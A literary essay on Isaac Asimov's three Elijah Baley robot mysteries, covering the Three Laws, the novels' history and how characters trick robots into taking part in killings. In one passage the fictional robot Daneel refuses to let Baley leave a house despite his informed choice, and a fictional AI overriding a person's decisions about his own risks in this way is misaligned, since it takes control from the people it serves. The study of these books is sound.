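# Isaac Asimov's robot detective novels: R. Daneel Olivaw and the Spacer worlds

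## The three novels, their world and the Three Laws

*The Caves of Steel* (1954), by Isaac Asimov, is the first of three science-fiction murder mysteries about Elijah Baley, a New York police detective, and R. Daneel Olivaw, the robot who works with him. *The Naked Sun* followed in 1957 and *The Robots of Dawn* in 1983. Asimov (1920–1992) was a Russian-born American biochemist who gave up university teaching to write. Most readers know him for his robot stories and for the Foundation series, about the fall of a galactic empire. *The Caves of Steel and The Naked Sun by Isaac Asimov* (Milicia, 2019) dates the events of the detective novels to around the year 5000. By then, eight billion people live on Earth in enclosed, rationed Cities, and most resent robots. The Spacers, descendants of the settlers of fifty other planets, are rich, long-lived and few, and robots do nearly all their work.

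Baley is forty-two when the series opens, and married with one son. He has a civil-service grade of C-5 and a tobacco ration of about two pipefuls a day. Daneel is a humaniform (human-looking) robot, and the Spacer who designed him used himself as the model. The "R." in his name stands for "Robot". At the end of chapter 1 of *The Caves of Steel*, Baley insists on saying "Robot" in full after learning that his partner Daneel will be living in his apartment.

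### The Three Laws of Robotics

Every robot in the novels has a positronic brain, a fictional device into which its makers build the Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human beings unless an order would break the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence, as long as this does not conflict with the other two.

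The opening scene of *The Caves of Steel* shows how the Second Law works in an office. Julius Enderby, the Commissioner of Police, sends the department's errand robot, R. Sammy, to tell Baley that the boss wants him. R. Sammy delivers the message and then stands at the desk until Baley tells him to go away. Enderby explains that he forgot to order the robot back to work afterwards. Nobody is in danger, so only the Second Law applies, and R. Sammy follows the order exactly as Enderby gave it.

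If Baley had collapsed on hearing the message, the First Law would have made R. Sammy help him, even if Enderby had ordered the robot to come straight back. If Baley had lost his temper and told R. Sammy to jump out of the Commissioner's window, the robot would have had to jump, because obedience ranks above self-preservation. The First Law would have stopped R. Sammy from obeying an order to push Baley out.

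Asimov traces the Laws to a conversation on 23 December 1940 with John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*. He first set them out in full in "Runaround", which Campbell published in March 1942. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac*, each man gave the other most of the credit. The same entry treats the Laws more as a kind of jurisprudence than as science, which suits them. They replaced the murderous robot of the pulp magazines with a machine under a legal code, and Asimov then wrote many stories about loopholes in the code. In "Runaround", for example, a casually worded order and an unusually strong Third Law cancel each other out, and the robot runs in circles. The ranking of the Laws is firmer in the detective novels, and by 1953 regular readers of the magazines had known it for eleven years.

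### Earth and the Spacer worlds

Baley's New York covers two thousand square miles, against about three hundred for the present city, according to Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, October 1953*. A roof and walls enclose all of it. People eat in communal kitchens and wash in communal bathrooms, and how comfortably they do so depends on their grade. Promotion to C-6 would give Baley a seat on the expressway in the rush hour, a better choice of food and perhaps a better apartment. If he lost his job, he would lose what he already has. R. Sammy has the job that used to belong to Vince Barrett, a bright and popular boy who now works on the yeast farms and comes back to the department to beg for any job at all. Barrett's story, told in a few lines of office gossip in chapter 1, is enough to explain why Earth's people hate robots.

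The plots also depend on the fear of open space. Most people on Earth never leave the Cities, and robots run the farms and mines outside. In chapter 1 of *The Naked Sun*, Baley grips the armrests throughout an hour-long flight to Washington, although the plane has no windows and both runways are covered.

The Spacers reached the other planets first and closed them to immigrants from Earth. They have bred disease out of their societies and avoid contact with Earth's people for fear of infection. They are also much stronger than Earth. When Baley was a small boy, Spacer cruisers landed soldiers in Washington, New York and Moscow to collect what the Spacers claimed Earth owed them. If a Spacer dies on Earth, the cruisers could return.

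### The three cases

In *The Caves of Steel*, someone has killed Roj Nemennuh Sarton, the roboticist who designed Daneel, with a blaster. Sarton lived in Spacetown, a small Spacer settlement of low domes at the edge of New York. The Spacers say an Earthman did it. Many people have a motive, because the Medievalists, who long for life before the Cities and oppose robots, have sympathisers everywhere. But the guards at the gate let no Earthman bring a weapon in, and the investigators find no blaster in Spacetown. The other way in is across open country, which hardly anyone from a City could bring himself to cross on foot. A robot could cross it easily but could not kill a person.

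*The Naked Sun* sends Baley to Solaria, a Spacer world with 20,000 people and about 10,000 robots per person. The victim, Rikaine Delmarre, ran the planet's birth centre and died at home from a blow to the head. Solarians meet by projected image, which they call "viewing", and are repelled by meeting in person, which they call "seeing", so almost nobody could have borne to come within arm's reach of him. His wife Gladia was in the house but remembers nothing, and there is no weapon. The only witness is a robot whose positronic brain broke down because a human being came to harm in front of it. Random House's page for the book describes the case as "two clear impossibilities": either a robot killed Delmarre, or the killer was a woman who loved him so much that she never came into his presence. This simplifies the novel, in which Gladia did sometimes see her husband in person and the missing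 weapon is what protects her at first.

*The Robots of Dawn* is set on Aurora, the leading Spacer world, and its victim is R. Jander Panell, a humaniform robot of the same type as Daneel, whose mind has been destroyed. Han Fastolfe, who built Jander, denies doing it but says that nobody else alive has the skill, which is the best evidence against him. Fastolfe leads the Auroran politicians who favour Earth, and if he is disgraced, Earth could lose its chance to settle new planets. Baley therefore has to prove the prime suspect innocent, according to Penguin Random House's plot summary.

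### How the books came about

Asimov told the history of the series in a 1983 introduction. By 1952 he thought he had finished with robots. His collection *I, Robot* had come out two years earlier and seemed to close the subject, and he doubted that robots could sustain a whole novel. On 19 April 1952 Horace Gold, the editor of *Galaxy Science Fiction*, suggested a novel about an overpopulated world in which robots were taking people's jobs. Asimov found the idea depressing. Gold then told him to add a murder and give the detective a robot partner, who would replace him if he failed to solve it. Asimov liked this much better. The threat of replacement remains in the finished book, where Enderby warns Baley in chapter 1 that there are robots able to do the work of both of them.

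*Galaxy* ran *The Caves of Steel* from October to December 1953, and Doubleday published it as a book the following February. It sold better than anything Asimov had written before. His new enthusiasm for popular science delayed the sequel, which he began in October 1955. He offered the serial to Campbell, partly because he felt guilty about giving his previous two to Gold. *Astounding* printed it in the last three months of 1956.

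Doubleday wanted a trilogy, and Asimov had a plan for one. *The Caves of Steel* showed a world of many humans and few robots, *The Naked Sun* showed the reverse, and the third book would be set on Aurora, where the two would be evenly mixed. He started it in July 1958, on a family holiday at Marshfield, Massachusetts, under the title *The Bounds of Infinity*, and gave up after four chapters. He had also planned a much stronger love story, but decided he could manage neither the romance nor the even mix of humans and robots. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places this failure in a longer period, from 1958 to about 1980, when Asimov wrote little science fiction. He partly blamed Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, for spoiling the field for him.

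Readers kept asking for the third book for twenty-five years. Asimov delivered *The Robots of Dawn* in March 1983, and Doubleday published it that October. It kept the Auroran setting of his 1958 attempt but, he said, was otherwise unconnected to it. It is about twice as long as either of the other two novels.

The plan resembles a loose experiment in which the detective and the Laws stay the same while the proportion of people to robots takes three different values. Solaria also differs from Earth in wealth, lifespan and manners, so a reader cannot attribute everything strange about the Solarians to their robots. Asimov was looking back after three decades, and he may have remembered the pattern as tidier than it was when he was writing.

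The BBC televised *The Caves of Steel* in 1964, with Peter Cushing as Baley, and *The Naked Sun* in 1969. It broadcast a radio version of *The Caves of Steel* in 1989. In January 2025, Armstrong (2025) reported in *12 Years a Slave Writer Helming Adaptation of Isaac Asimov’s The Caves* that a feature film of the novel was in development, with John Ridley directing from a script he wrote with Cheo Hodari Coker. No news of a cast or a shoot has followed, and in June 2026 Pak (2026), in *This Isaac Asimov Detective Book Should Be Hollywood's Next Big Sci-Fi Blockbuster*, was still urging Hollywood to film the novel.

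### Campbell's objection and the fair-play reply

Campbell had often said that a science-fiction mystery was a contradiction in terms. The classic detective story is a contest in which the reader gets the same facts as the detective and could, in principle, reach the answer first. In a story about the present, common knowledge limits the possible answers: murderers cannot walk through walls, for example. The writer of a story about the future decides what is possible, and can put off deciding until the last chapter. A detective who is stuck can then produce a machine that replays the past, which the reader had no fair chance of foreseeing.

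Asimov took the danger seriously and set out to write a mystery that "would not cheat the reader". He fixed the rules of the world before the puzzle begins and then kept to them. Most of the rules that matter in *The Caves of Steel* are prohibitions: a robot cannot harm a human being, and a man from the Cities cannot face the open. Readers can test their theories of the crime against these rules. The book does contain one device of the kind that worried Campbell, a scanner that lets Daneel read people's emotions from their brain waves. But Asimov describes it well before the end, and it wrongly clears the culprit, so it gives Baley no unfair help.

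The most important clue is a pair of spectacles, which appears in chapter 1, before Baley has heard of the murder. Commissioner Enderby wears glasses in an age of contact lenses, which Baley puts down to vanity. Baley notices that something about Enderby's face looks wrong and works out that the glasses are new. Enderby says he broke the old pair three days ago. A few pages later he says that a Spacer died three days ago, that he had an appointment with the victim, and that he would have discovered the body in another five minutes. Asimov also mentions that the lenses are concave, which means Enderby is short-sighted.

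Asimov shows the reader all of this but hides its significance behind an innocent explanation. Baley imagines the Spacers breaking the news to Enderby, who takes off his glasses to polish them and drops them in his distress. No one has told Baley that this happened, but the picture is funny and fits Enderby, so most readers will probably accept it. In fact Enderby is the killer, and he broke the glasses before he fired. His motive appears in the same conversation, when he opens a window he has had specially installed and praises the days when people lived close to nature. The clue doesn't depend on any invented technology, only on the facts that glasses can break and that short-sighted people see badly without them.

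Reviewers in the 1950s thought the combination worked. Anthony Boucher, who wrote detective novels himself, and J. Francis McComas reviewed *The Caves of Steel* in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in May 1954 and judged it the most successful attempt so far to join the two kinds of novel. P. Schuyler Miller, writing in Campbell's magazine, thought the book "as honest a combination" of the two as any that had yet appeared, although Campbell had said such a story could not be honest. When *The Naked Sun* appeared, Floyd C. Gale suggested in *Galaxy* that Asimov was laying the groundwork for a new category, the science-fiction detective story. *Galaxy* had commissioned the first novel, which gave Gale some reason to be kind to the second, but Boucher and McComas had no such stake. The Kirkus review of *The Naked Sun* paid more attention to the society than to the puzzle, and noted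 that Baley has to learn to interpret Solarian customs before he can make progress on the crime.

*The Robots of Dawn* meets Campbell's standard less well because its solution depends on a robot who can secretly read minds. Asimov plants hints, and his 1941 story "Liar!" had already featured a mind-reading robot. But a reader who knows only the two earlier Baley novels has no reason to consider that a robot might have this ability.

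## How people use robots to commit murder

Nearly everyone in the novels believes that the First Law prevents a robot from having any part in a murder, so detectives can rule robots out as suspects. In chapter 6 of *The Naked Sun*, Baley says that a robot was at the scene when Rikaine Delmarre died, and Daneel answers that it cannot have been, because it would have prevented the crime. Hannis Gruer, Solaria's head of security, puts down the glass of water he was about to drink and agrees. A few minutes later he drinks it, clutches his throat and collapses. A robot served the water, and Gruer was the only human in the house.

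In *The Caves of Steel*, Baley wrongly suspects that Daneel's makers left out the First Law and that Daneel killed Sarton. Dr. Gerrigel, a roboticist from Washington, examines Daneel and finds the Law in place. He also thinks designers could not simply omit it, because they would have to work out the theory of the positronic brain again from the beginning. Baley is looking for a faulty robot, but the robots that help to kill people in these two books are all working properly when they do so.

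The argument fails because it assumes that whoever causes harm also knows about it and intends it. In an ordinary poisoning, the poisoner knows what is in the bottle, wants the victim dead and pours the dose. When a criminal uses robots, only he intends the death, a robot pours the dose, and no robot knows the facts that would make it stop.

### Baley's version of the First Law

At the start of chapter 13, a boy has just shot an arrow at Baley. Klorissa, who was Delmarre's assistant at the birth centre, repeats the usual argument when she says the arrow cannot be poisonous because a robot was with the boy. Baley replies, "What is the First Law, I wonder?" Later in the chapter he answers his own question, telling Jothan Leebig, Solaria's leading roboticist, that a robot may do nothing that, "to its knowledge", will harm a human being, and may not "knowingly" let one come to harm.

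Baley's wording of the First Law is about what the robot believes when it acts, rather than about the result, as in the familiar wording. In one sense he has only described how the Law must always have worked, since no machine can respond to a danger it doesn't know about. But Solarians can take the familiar wording to mean that their robots can never take part in a killing. Baley's wording makes it clear that a robot can, if its information is wrong or incomplete.

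Solarian children also exploit robots' false beliefs about harm. Klorissa has seen a three-year-old stop a dozen robots by falsely shouting that they would hurt him. Only a very advanced robot can understand that a child might lie. These robots stopped because they believed him, just as a robot will serve poison if it believes the drink is safe.

Knowing that an action will hurt a human does not always stop a robot. Klorissa describes how Delmarre disciplined children over the viewer by giving a robot precise orders to spank them. The robot knew that spanking hurts, but Delmarre was skilful enough to make it continue, and it usually needed only a routine adjustment afterwards. Klorissa says that she would only ruin robots if she tried. The First Law seems to weigh very heavily in a robot's decisions without being absolute. To make a robot kill knowingly, a murderer would have to find something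 that outweighed a human life, and it is much easier to deceive the robot.

### R. Sammy and the blaster

Commissioner Enderby is secretly a Medievalist, and he wants to destroy Daneel. He cannot take a blaster past the guards at Spacetown, and he cannot face the walk across open country. R. Sammy, the department's errand robot, can make the walk easily, so Enderby orders him to carry the blaster out of the City to Spacetown. Enderby goes through the gate unarmed, meets the robot, takes the blaster, fires it and hands it back. R. Sammy then walks home with it, which is why the investigators find no blaster.

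The investigators had ruled out robots and Earthmen separately. They had not considered that a man and a robot might do half each.

R. Sammy knew that he was carrying a weapon, but Enderby did not need to tell him why. For a police robot, fetching a blaster for the Commissioner of Police is much like an ordinary errand. The route was odd, but the Three Laws do not require a robot to investigate odd orders, and R. Sammy does so little unprompted that he stands at a desk until someone tells him to leave.

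R. Sammy might have helped Enderby even if he had known the truth, because Enderby was planning to shoot a robot and the First Law protects only human beings. R. Sammy might have worried that a shot in Sarton's house could hit Sarton, but he would have had no other reason to refuse. The Laws don't protect robots from people, which matters again when somebody destroys Jander in *The Robots of Dawn*.

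The plan goes wrong because Enderby is nervous. He takes off his glasses to clean them, then drops and breaks them. Without them he cannot tell Daneel from Sarton, who built the robot to look like himself, and he shoots Sarton. So Enderby also causes a death without intending it. Daneel's brain-wave scanner had cleared him because it showed that he could not plan to kill a person, and he had not planned to. Baley solves the case in chapter 18 with a film of the scene that shows broken glass near the body.

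R. Sammy could still tell someone where the blaster had been. Enderby destroys him with an alpha-sprayer, a device whose radiation ruins a positronic brain. The sprayer comes from a power plant that Baley has recently passed through, so suspicion falls on Baley. R. Sammy has no defence, because he would have to obey an order to stand still, or even to hold the device to his own head. Enderby could have ordered him to keep quiet, but a persistent detective might have found an order that made him talk.

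### The water in Gruer's glass

The attempt on Gruer shows the method most clearly, because the poisoner never goes near him. Gruer has no wife living with him, and Gladia, whom he suspects of killing Delmarre, is at home more than a thousand miles away. Gruer drinks the poison while talking to Baley by projected image. Daneel, whom Gruer has sent away to check the windows, returns just afterwards and orders Gruer's robots to search the house and grounds, but they find nobody else. Baley thinks this makes the puzzle clearer, though Daneel thinks it makes it harder, since it seems to leave nobody who could have added the poison.

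The robot that served the water can still talk, although it now limps and lisps. It says the water came from the reservoir tap, which has a purifying system that would probably have removed any poison. But Gruer disliked very cold water, so he had given the robots a standing order to pour it an hour before meals. The pitcher stood in the kitchen for that hour, and anyone who knew about this habit could have poisoned the water then.

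In chapter 13, Baley explains to Leebig how someone could have used robots to commit murder, with a glass of milk as his example. The murderer gives a robot some liquid and tells it to pour the liquid into the milk, saying that the liquid is harmless, that he only wants to see its effect on milk, and that the mixture will go down the drain afterwards. He then orders the robot to forget what it has done. The robot that originally poured the milk knows nothing about this and serves it to a man, who drinks it and dies.

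The promise to throw the milk away matters most, because a robot that expects nobody to drink the milk has no reason to think about human safety. Baley admits that a robot would ask questions if told to put a strange liquid in a drink and then serve it. It might refuse even after hearing that the liquid was harmless.

Leebig first shouts "No!" and then says that the real murderer would be the man who gave the orders. Baley accepts this, but says the robots would still be the instruments. Leebig insists that no one would give such orders, and Baley answers that someone already has. Pressed for his expert opinion, Leebig says very quietly that two robots could do it. He then recovers a little and says that the idea is only theoretical, that the orders would have to be very clever, and that the remedy is to make robots more foolproof. He has good reason to be uncomfortable, because he arranged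 the poisoning himself.

He is right that it would take skill. Solarian robots talk to one another by radio, so the robot with the poison might have mentioned its experiment to the one that served the drink. The order to forget reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. But Solaria is an unusually good place to try the trick. Its robots specialise so narrowly that each one often does a small part of a job without seeing the rest. They also take orders over the viewer from people outside the household, so the poisoner could have done everything from another estate. Gruer's robots obey Daneel this way, believing he is a man.

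Leebig's remedy is less convincing. A cleverer robot would notice more of the strange requests, but a murderer could divide the work into smaller pieces until none of them looked strange. A robot could also become too suspicious to be useful. It could not set a table with knives if it refused every task that might later help someone do harm. To be sure of preventing the murder, it would need to know why people had given other robots their orders, and the murderer lies about those reasons.

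### The arrow

In the attempt on Baley in chapter 12, the murderer uses a child as well as a robot. The boys at the birth centre learn archery because it lets them compete without touching each other, and some of them shoot at the robots for fun. A robot carrying arrows for Bik, the best archer there, gives him one with poison on its blunt tip. This arrow has grey vanes, while all the others have black ones. When Bik asks about the stranger, the robot says that he is an Earthman, an inferior human who breeds disease. Bik shoots at him. Klorissa shouts a warning and Baley, already struggling with the open air, panics and drops to the ground. The arrow hits the tree behind him.

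Bik, a small boy, admits he was aiming to hit Baley but apparently knew nothing about the poison. The robot says it picked the arrow by chance. It cannot say who told it about Earthmen, because it has only the information in its memory. Someone has given the robot a poisoned arrow and spoken badly of Baley to it, leaving Bik to do the shooting.

This plot is the least believable. Baley had decided to go outside only minutes earlier, when Klorissa suggested it, and he still had to come within range of a boy who wanted to shoot him. The plot makes more sense as a gamble that carried little risk for the murderer. If it failed, he could try something else, and nobody could connect him with the arrow.

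### The robot's arm

The murder of Delmarre depends mainly on his wife Gladia's temper. Delmarre and Leebig have been developing experimental robots together, and Delmarre tests some of them at home, including one with detachable limbs. Leebig lives on the next estate and used to take long walks with Gladia by viewer, each of them on their own land. He knows that she and Delmarre quarrel. He instructs the robot to detach its arm and hand it to her at the height of an argument. Gladia, furious, hits Delmarre with the heavy metal arm, then loses consciousness and afterwards remembers nothing.

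In this case Leebig did not need to lie about the object. The robot knew it was giving Gladia an arm, which was harmless unless someone used it as a weapon. To see the danger, the robot would have had to predict what Gladia would do in anger. Solaria had gone two centuries without a violent crime, so the robot had little reason to expect one.

Asimov gives the reader fair clues to both parts of this solution. In chapter 8, Gladia loses her temper with Baley over dinner and raises a table knife at his image, just after Daneel has politely warned her that she may cut herself. Baley decides that the killer must have qualities she lacks, which is true of the person who planned the murder but not of the person who struck the blow. In chapter 13, Leebig boasts about the robots of the future and asks why a robot should not have interchangeable limbs.

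Baley accuses Leebig at a meeting of the suspects, held by viewer in chapter 17, and Daneel goes to arrest him. Leebig cannot bear to meet anyone in person and believes Daneel is human, so he kills himself before Daneel can reach him. Daneel, who is working for Baley, is thus another robot that helps to cause a death, presumably without foreseeing it.

Baley reveals Gladia's part only in chapter 18, when he reports to his government back on Earth. He regards her as Leebig's instrument, much as the robot was. That view is generous, and Baley has grown fond of her. Leebig certainly exploited both Gladia and the robot, but the robot did not know that anyone would get hurt, while Gladia must have known, however briefly, that she was hitting her husband.

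### Robots as witnesses

Solarian courts, unlike those on Earth, accept evidence from robots, and the robot in Delmarre's laboratory should have been an excellent witness. But by the time the household robots arrived, it could only move about aimlessly and repeat "You're going to kill me", probably Delmarre's last words.

Gruer explains in chapter 6 that a robot that sees someone come to harm has failed to obey the First Law, even if it could have done nothing, and that the conflict damages its positronic brain. The amount of damage varies. Daneel, who returns to the viewing room just after Gruer has collapsed, is briefly weak at the knees and reports "cloggings" in his thought paths. The robot that served the water is left with a limp and a lisp. Delmarre's robot, which was in the same room and had supplied the weapon, never recovers.

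The safety mechanism helps the murderer by damaging the robot that saw most of the crime, leaving it less able than the others to describe what happened. The undamaged robots then remove evidence as part of their normal household duties, which nobody has told them to stop. They wash Delmarre's body and prepare it for cremation before any investigator can look at it, and they clear away the pitcher from Gruer's kitchen.

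As the robotics expert, Leebig took charge of the broken robot, and Solaria scrapped it. He could also order any robots that had noticed blood on its arm to forget it. He expected everyone to blame Gladia, but he had made the weapon too hard to find. With the arm back in place, the investigators could not explain what she had used, and this gave Baley a reason to doubt her guilt.

### Warships without crews

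Before he died, Delmarre told Gruer that the whole human race was in danger. Gruer suspected a secret organisation. Baley traces the danger to Leebig, who wants to build spaceships with their own positronic brains. Leebig hints at this in his speech about interchangeable limbs, when he asks why a robot should work a set of controls if the controls could contain the brain.

In chapter 17, Baley explains that a ship of this kind would carry no people, so it would assume that other ships carried none either. Its builders could make sure that it never received a message from an enemy crew. It would then attack a crewed ship without hesitation, even with the First Law in its brain working perfectly. It would also fight better than a crewed ship, because it would need no air, food or water and could use the space for armour and weapons. A few of these ships would be an answer to Baley's question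 in chapter 8 about what 20,000 Solarians could do against hundreds of millions of other Spacers.

The robots in Gruer's house did not know what was in his water, though they knew he was human. The warship would know what its weapons do, but not that there was anybody to hurt. It would not depend on a single criminal's clever orders, because its ignorance would be part of its design. Baley does not discuss what would happen if the ship found bodies in the wreckage after a battle. It might break down, as Delmarre's robot did, so its builders would have to prevent it from ever examining what it had destroyed.

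A simpler way to get a robot to harm someone may be to teach it that the person is less than fully human. The robot with the arrows says that it would have protected Baley, "even an Earthman", but that Bik moved too quickly. Baley suspects that it hesitated because someone had taught it to see him as less than fully human. If he is right, a few sentences in its memory were enough to weaken the First Law. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the sequel to the three Baley novels, the Solarians go much further and build robots that recognise people as human only if they speak with a Solarian accent. These robots are free to kill everyone else.

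## Baley and Daneel: trust, protection and judgement

Daneel's makers built him to study human psychology, and his scanner reads Baley's moods without Baley noticing. Baley can judge Daneel only by his behaviour and by what roboticists say about him, and in *The Caves of Steel* he misjudges the robot twice.

### Two accusations

At the end of chapter 7, on his first visit to Spacetown, Baley announces that nobody has murdered Sarton. He thinks the Spacers blasted a robot copy of Sarton, showed Commissioner Enderby the remains, and sent the real Sarton into New York under the name of Daneel, so that a dead Spacer and a few riots would give them an excuse to occupy Earth. Baley has Enderby watch by projected image, because he thinks the Spacers might kill him without a witness out of their reach.

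Baley's evidence is that Daneel does things a robot should not do. Baley has seen in the communal washroom that Daneel's body is complete down to organs a robot has no use for. Han Fastolfe, who runs the Spacers' side of the investigation, answers that a partial likeness would be useless. Daneel also went back to the washroom during the night. He says he was looking for a listening device, which a spy could set up unnoticed because people in the Cities never look at one another in the washrooms. Baley's best point is that Daneel pointed a blaster at a crowd about to riot in a shoe shop, which no robot with the First Law should be able to do. Fastolfe replies that an advanced robot follows the letter of the Law, and that the threat hurt nobody and prevented a riot.

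Fastolfe then asks whether Baley has tried sticking a pin into Daneel. Baley could also have felt for a pulse, or noticed that Daneel sometimes goes for minutes without breathing. Daneel pinches a fingertip, his arm falls open, and Baley sees steel rods inside and blacks out. Baley had built an elaborate theory without making any of these simple checks. He also badly wanted the Spacers to be guilty, because he could lose his rank and his family's comforts if he failed on the case.

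In chapter 12, Baley accepts that Daneel is a robot and accuses him of murder. A robot could easily have crossed the open country, and Daneel could have hidden the blaster in his food sac, the internal pouch that holds food he pretends to eat. The accusation works only if Daneel lacks the First Law. Gerrigel, the visiting roboticist, estimates that it would take fifty years to work out the theory for a brain without it. Baley suggests that designers trying to imitate a human brain might have left the Law out by accident.

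Gerrigel offers to test Daneel on the spot. He explains that the First Law affects everything a robot does, so a robot without it would react wrongly in two dozen obvious ways. He takes out a stopwatch, a handbook and a slide rule with three scales. He asks Daneel the sex of the older of two cousins if the younger is a girl, and Daneel says he cannot tell from the information given. He has Daneel touch the tip of one of his fingers. After fifteen minutes he declares that Daneel has the First Law, and compares the test to a doctor tapping a patient's knee. Asimov never explains how the answers reveal the Law, so the reader, like Baley, has to take Gerrigel's word.

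Baley objects that someone who had never heard of Braille might see a blind man reading and conclude that the man could see. Gerrigel replies that he was testing the equivalent of the eyes themselves. When Baley asks whether Daneel could have faked his answers, Gerrigel says that roboticists can analyse a robot's brain completely and know what its responses must be. This is reassuring about robots built on the theory Gerrigel knows, but Daneel might not be one of them. Gerrigel also admits that he has never had to perform the test before, and he had shaken Daneel's hand and talked with him without realising that Daneel was a robot.

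Daneel settles the matter more simply by handing over his blaster and asking Baley to open it. The blaster is empty and has never held a charge. Daneel needed a weapon to pass as a detective, but a working one might have hurt somebody by accident.

Daneel approves of Baley's readiness to accuse him and says of Baley's reasons, "They were wrong, but they might easily have been right." He then suspects Baley's wife, Jessie, on similar grounds. She had sent their son Bentley to warn Baley of danger. Daneel argues that a mother would do this only if she thought the boy would be safer than she was, so she must have expected the conspirators to recognise her. Baley is furious, but Jessie arrives moments later and confesses that she has been going to Medievalist meetings. Baley had kept looking for the killer in Spacetown partly because he was afraid of what he might find at home. Daneel is a useful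 partner here because he doesn't share Baley's loyalty to Jessie.

### Daneel's idea of justice

Three days before the visit to Spacetown, Fastolfe had supervised the installation of a drive for justice in Daneel's brain. During the first accusation, Baley argues that only a human being could talk about justice, because it is an abstraction. Fastolfe tells him to ask Daneel for a definition, and Daneel says that justice is "that which exists when all the laws are enforced". By this definition an unjust law is a contradiction in terms, whereas a human being can believe that a law is bad and that enforcing it would be unjust.

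Daneel's definition has some merit, because anyone can check whether the police are enforcing a law, while people may never agree on whether it is fair. In a master's thesis, Googe (2017) describes the Three Laws similarly, as a practical ethics based on behaviour that people can easily explain and enforce. But Daneel's definition would have him enforce terrible laws as willingly as good ones.

Baley does not want every law enforced. In chapter 14 he asks Daneel to leave Jessie's name out of their report. Daneel objects that the report will then be incomplete and inaccurate, but he agrees once Baley assures him that she has nothing more to tell. Soon afterwards Baley tells him the biblical story of the woman taken in adultery. Her accusers bring her to Jesus and remind him that the law punishes adultery by stoning. He says that whoever is without sin should throw the first stone. They all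 leave, and he tells her to go and sin no more.

Daneel asks why nobody stoned the woman if she was guilty. Baley explains that there is something higher than justice as Daneel defines it, which people call mercy or forgiveness. Daneel does not know the words. In the story, the woman had broken a law that was in force, so by Daneel's definition justice required her death. If sparing her was better, his definition leaves something out.

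In chapter 18, Baley exposes Enderby, then offers to let him escape prosecution if he uses his influence with the Medievalists to support the settlement of new planets. Daneel says he is beginning to understand Baley's earlier remarks, and that turning evil into good seems to him more just than destroying it. He then tells Enderby to go and sin no more. TV Tropes, a fan-edited catalogue of storytelling devices, lists his use of these exact words among the novel's biblical references.

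Daneel seems to have learned something. Nobody orders him to say this, and he applies the story to a case that Baley had not mentioned when he told it. However, mercy requires little sacrifice from the Spacers, since they want Earth's people to settle new planets and Enderby can help. The woman in the story had nothing to offer in return. The arrangement also keeps the truth about Sarton's death out of court, and by the start of *The Robots of Dawn* Enderby has resigned honourably. A robot that can set a law aside for the sake of a better result needs an opinion about what is good for people, which a robot that simply enforces every law does not.

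### Keeping Baley indoors

In *The Naked Sun*, Daneel is responsible for Baley's safety. On the drive from the spaceport on Solaria, Baley has the driver open the car's roof because he wants to face the sky. He looks up at the sun and is overcome, and Daneel pulls him back under cover.

The disagreement becomes serious in chapter 9. After the attempt on Gruer's life, Baley bullies Gruer's replacement, Corwin Attlebish, into letting him interview people in person. Daneel refuses to let Baley leave the house because a murderer is at large and the open air could make him ill.

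Daneel's refusal follows from the First Law's clause on inaction. If he expects Baley to be hurt outside, standing aside would break the Law. Baley cannot change this by ordering or threatening him. The Law makes no exception for someone who understands a risk and chooses to take it.

Baley escapes by using the household robots, which have been treating Daneel as a human master. He shows them the metal under Daneel's skin and orders them to hold Daneel in the house while he goes out. They have the First Law too, but they presumably know less than Daneel about Earth people and the open air, so they have less reason to stop Baley.

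Daneel turns out to be partly right. The poisoned arrow at the birth centre nearly kills Baley, and he later collapses while walking outdoors with Gladia. He had felt fit to travel, but people often misjudge their own strength, and a friend might well try to stop a frightened man from walking into danger. Baley could also have kept interviewing people by projected image, as Solarians do.

But Baley believes he can learn more about people by meeting them face to face, and his trip to the birth centre gives him much of what he needs to understand how someone could use robots to kill. If he had stayed indoors, the murderer would have remained free and Earth might have lost a chance to learn about the Spacers. Daneel acts on the danger he can see most clearly, which is the danger to Baley. His protection would also have stopped Baley from getting used to the open. In chapter 1 of *The Robots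 of Dawn*, Baley spends his free afternoon each week outside the City with a group of volunteers. He can now stay out for more than two hours, though it still tires him and his son says he goes home and lies in the dark afterwards.

Daneel never hides what he is doing. He forbids Baley to go and explains why, so Baley can argue with him and then outwit him. In the third novel, Baley meets a robot who gives people no chance to do either.

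### The death of Jander

Gladia moved to Aurora after the Solarian case, and Fastolfe lent her Jander, the humaniform robot, as a servant. Touch disgusted Solarians, while Aurorans treated sex so casually that it meant little to her. She began a sexual relationship with Jander and came to think of him as her husband. Her grief is real, but it is harder to say what the relationship was for Jander. The Second Law made him obey her, and the First Law would have made it hard for him to refuse if he thought refusing would hurt her.

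In *The Robots of Dawn*, Jander's brain stops working in a total and permanent mental freeze. Asimov prepares for this with a mild case in chapter 1. When Baley tells the messenger robot R. Geronimo to go away, the order conflicts with one from police headquarters. The robot turns back and forth and stands vibrating until Baley withdraws his order. People call this a roblock, short for "robot-block". Causing a permanent one in a brain as advanced as Jander's would take extraordinary skill.

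The Kirkus reviewer of *The Robots of Dawn* attributes "all this fuss over a dead robot" to politics. Auroran law does not treat the robot Jander's death as murder, although the cover copy of the Spanish edition, *Los robots del amanecer*, calls it one, but the case could ruin Fastolfe and his pro-Earth policy. Fastolfe says only he has the skill to cause the breakdown, but denies doing so. He therefore has to argue that Jander broke down by chance, though he admits the odds of this were tiny. His daughter Vasilia says he would do anything to advance psychohistory, a future science of predicting human behaviour, and might have destroyed Jander to study how Gladia reacted.

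Fastolfe's chief rival is Kelden Amadiro, head of the Robotics Institute. Amadiro wants Aurora to settle the Galaxy with the help of humaniform robots. Only Fastolfe knows how to build them, but Amadiro could learn the design by questioning one at length. Fastolfe guards Daneel closely, while Gladia often leaves Jander alone when she takes long walks with Santirix Gremionis, a clothes designer who is courting her. Amadiro encourages the courtship and questions Jander by projected image while she is out. Later he has someone sabotage Baley's car, hoping to get hold of Daneel.

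Baley has no direct proof of this. At a meeting with the Chairman of Aurora's legislature, he gets Amadiro to show that he knows Gladia thought of Jander as her husband. No Auroran would have guessed this, and Amadiro cannot say who told him. Baley says it must have been Jander. When he suggests that the questioning may have caused the breakdown, Amadiro loses his temper and says his tests were harmless, effectively admitting that he carried them out. Amadiro has to accept a compromise that gives Earth's people a share in settling the Galaxy, and Fastolfe gives the Institute his design.

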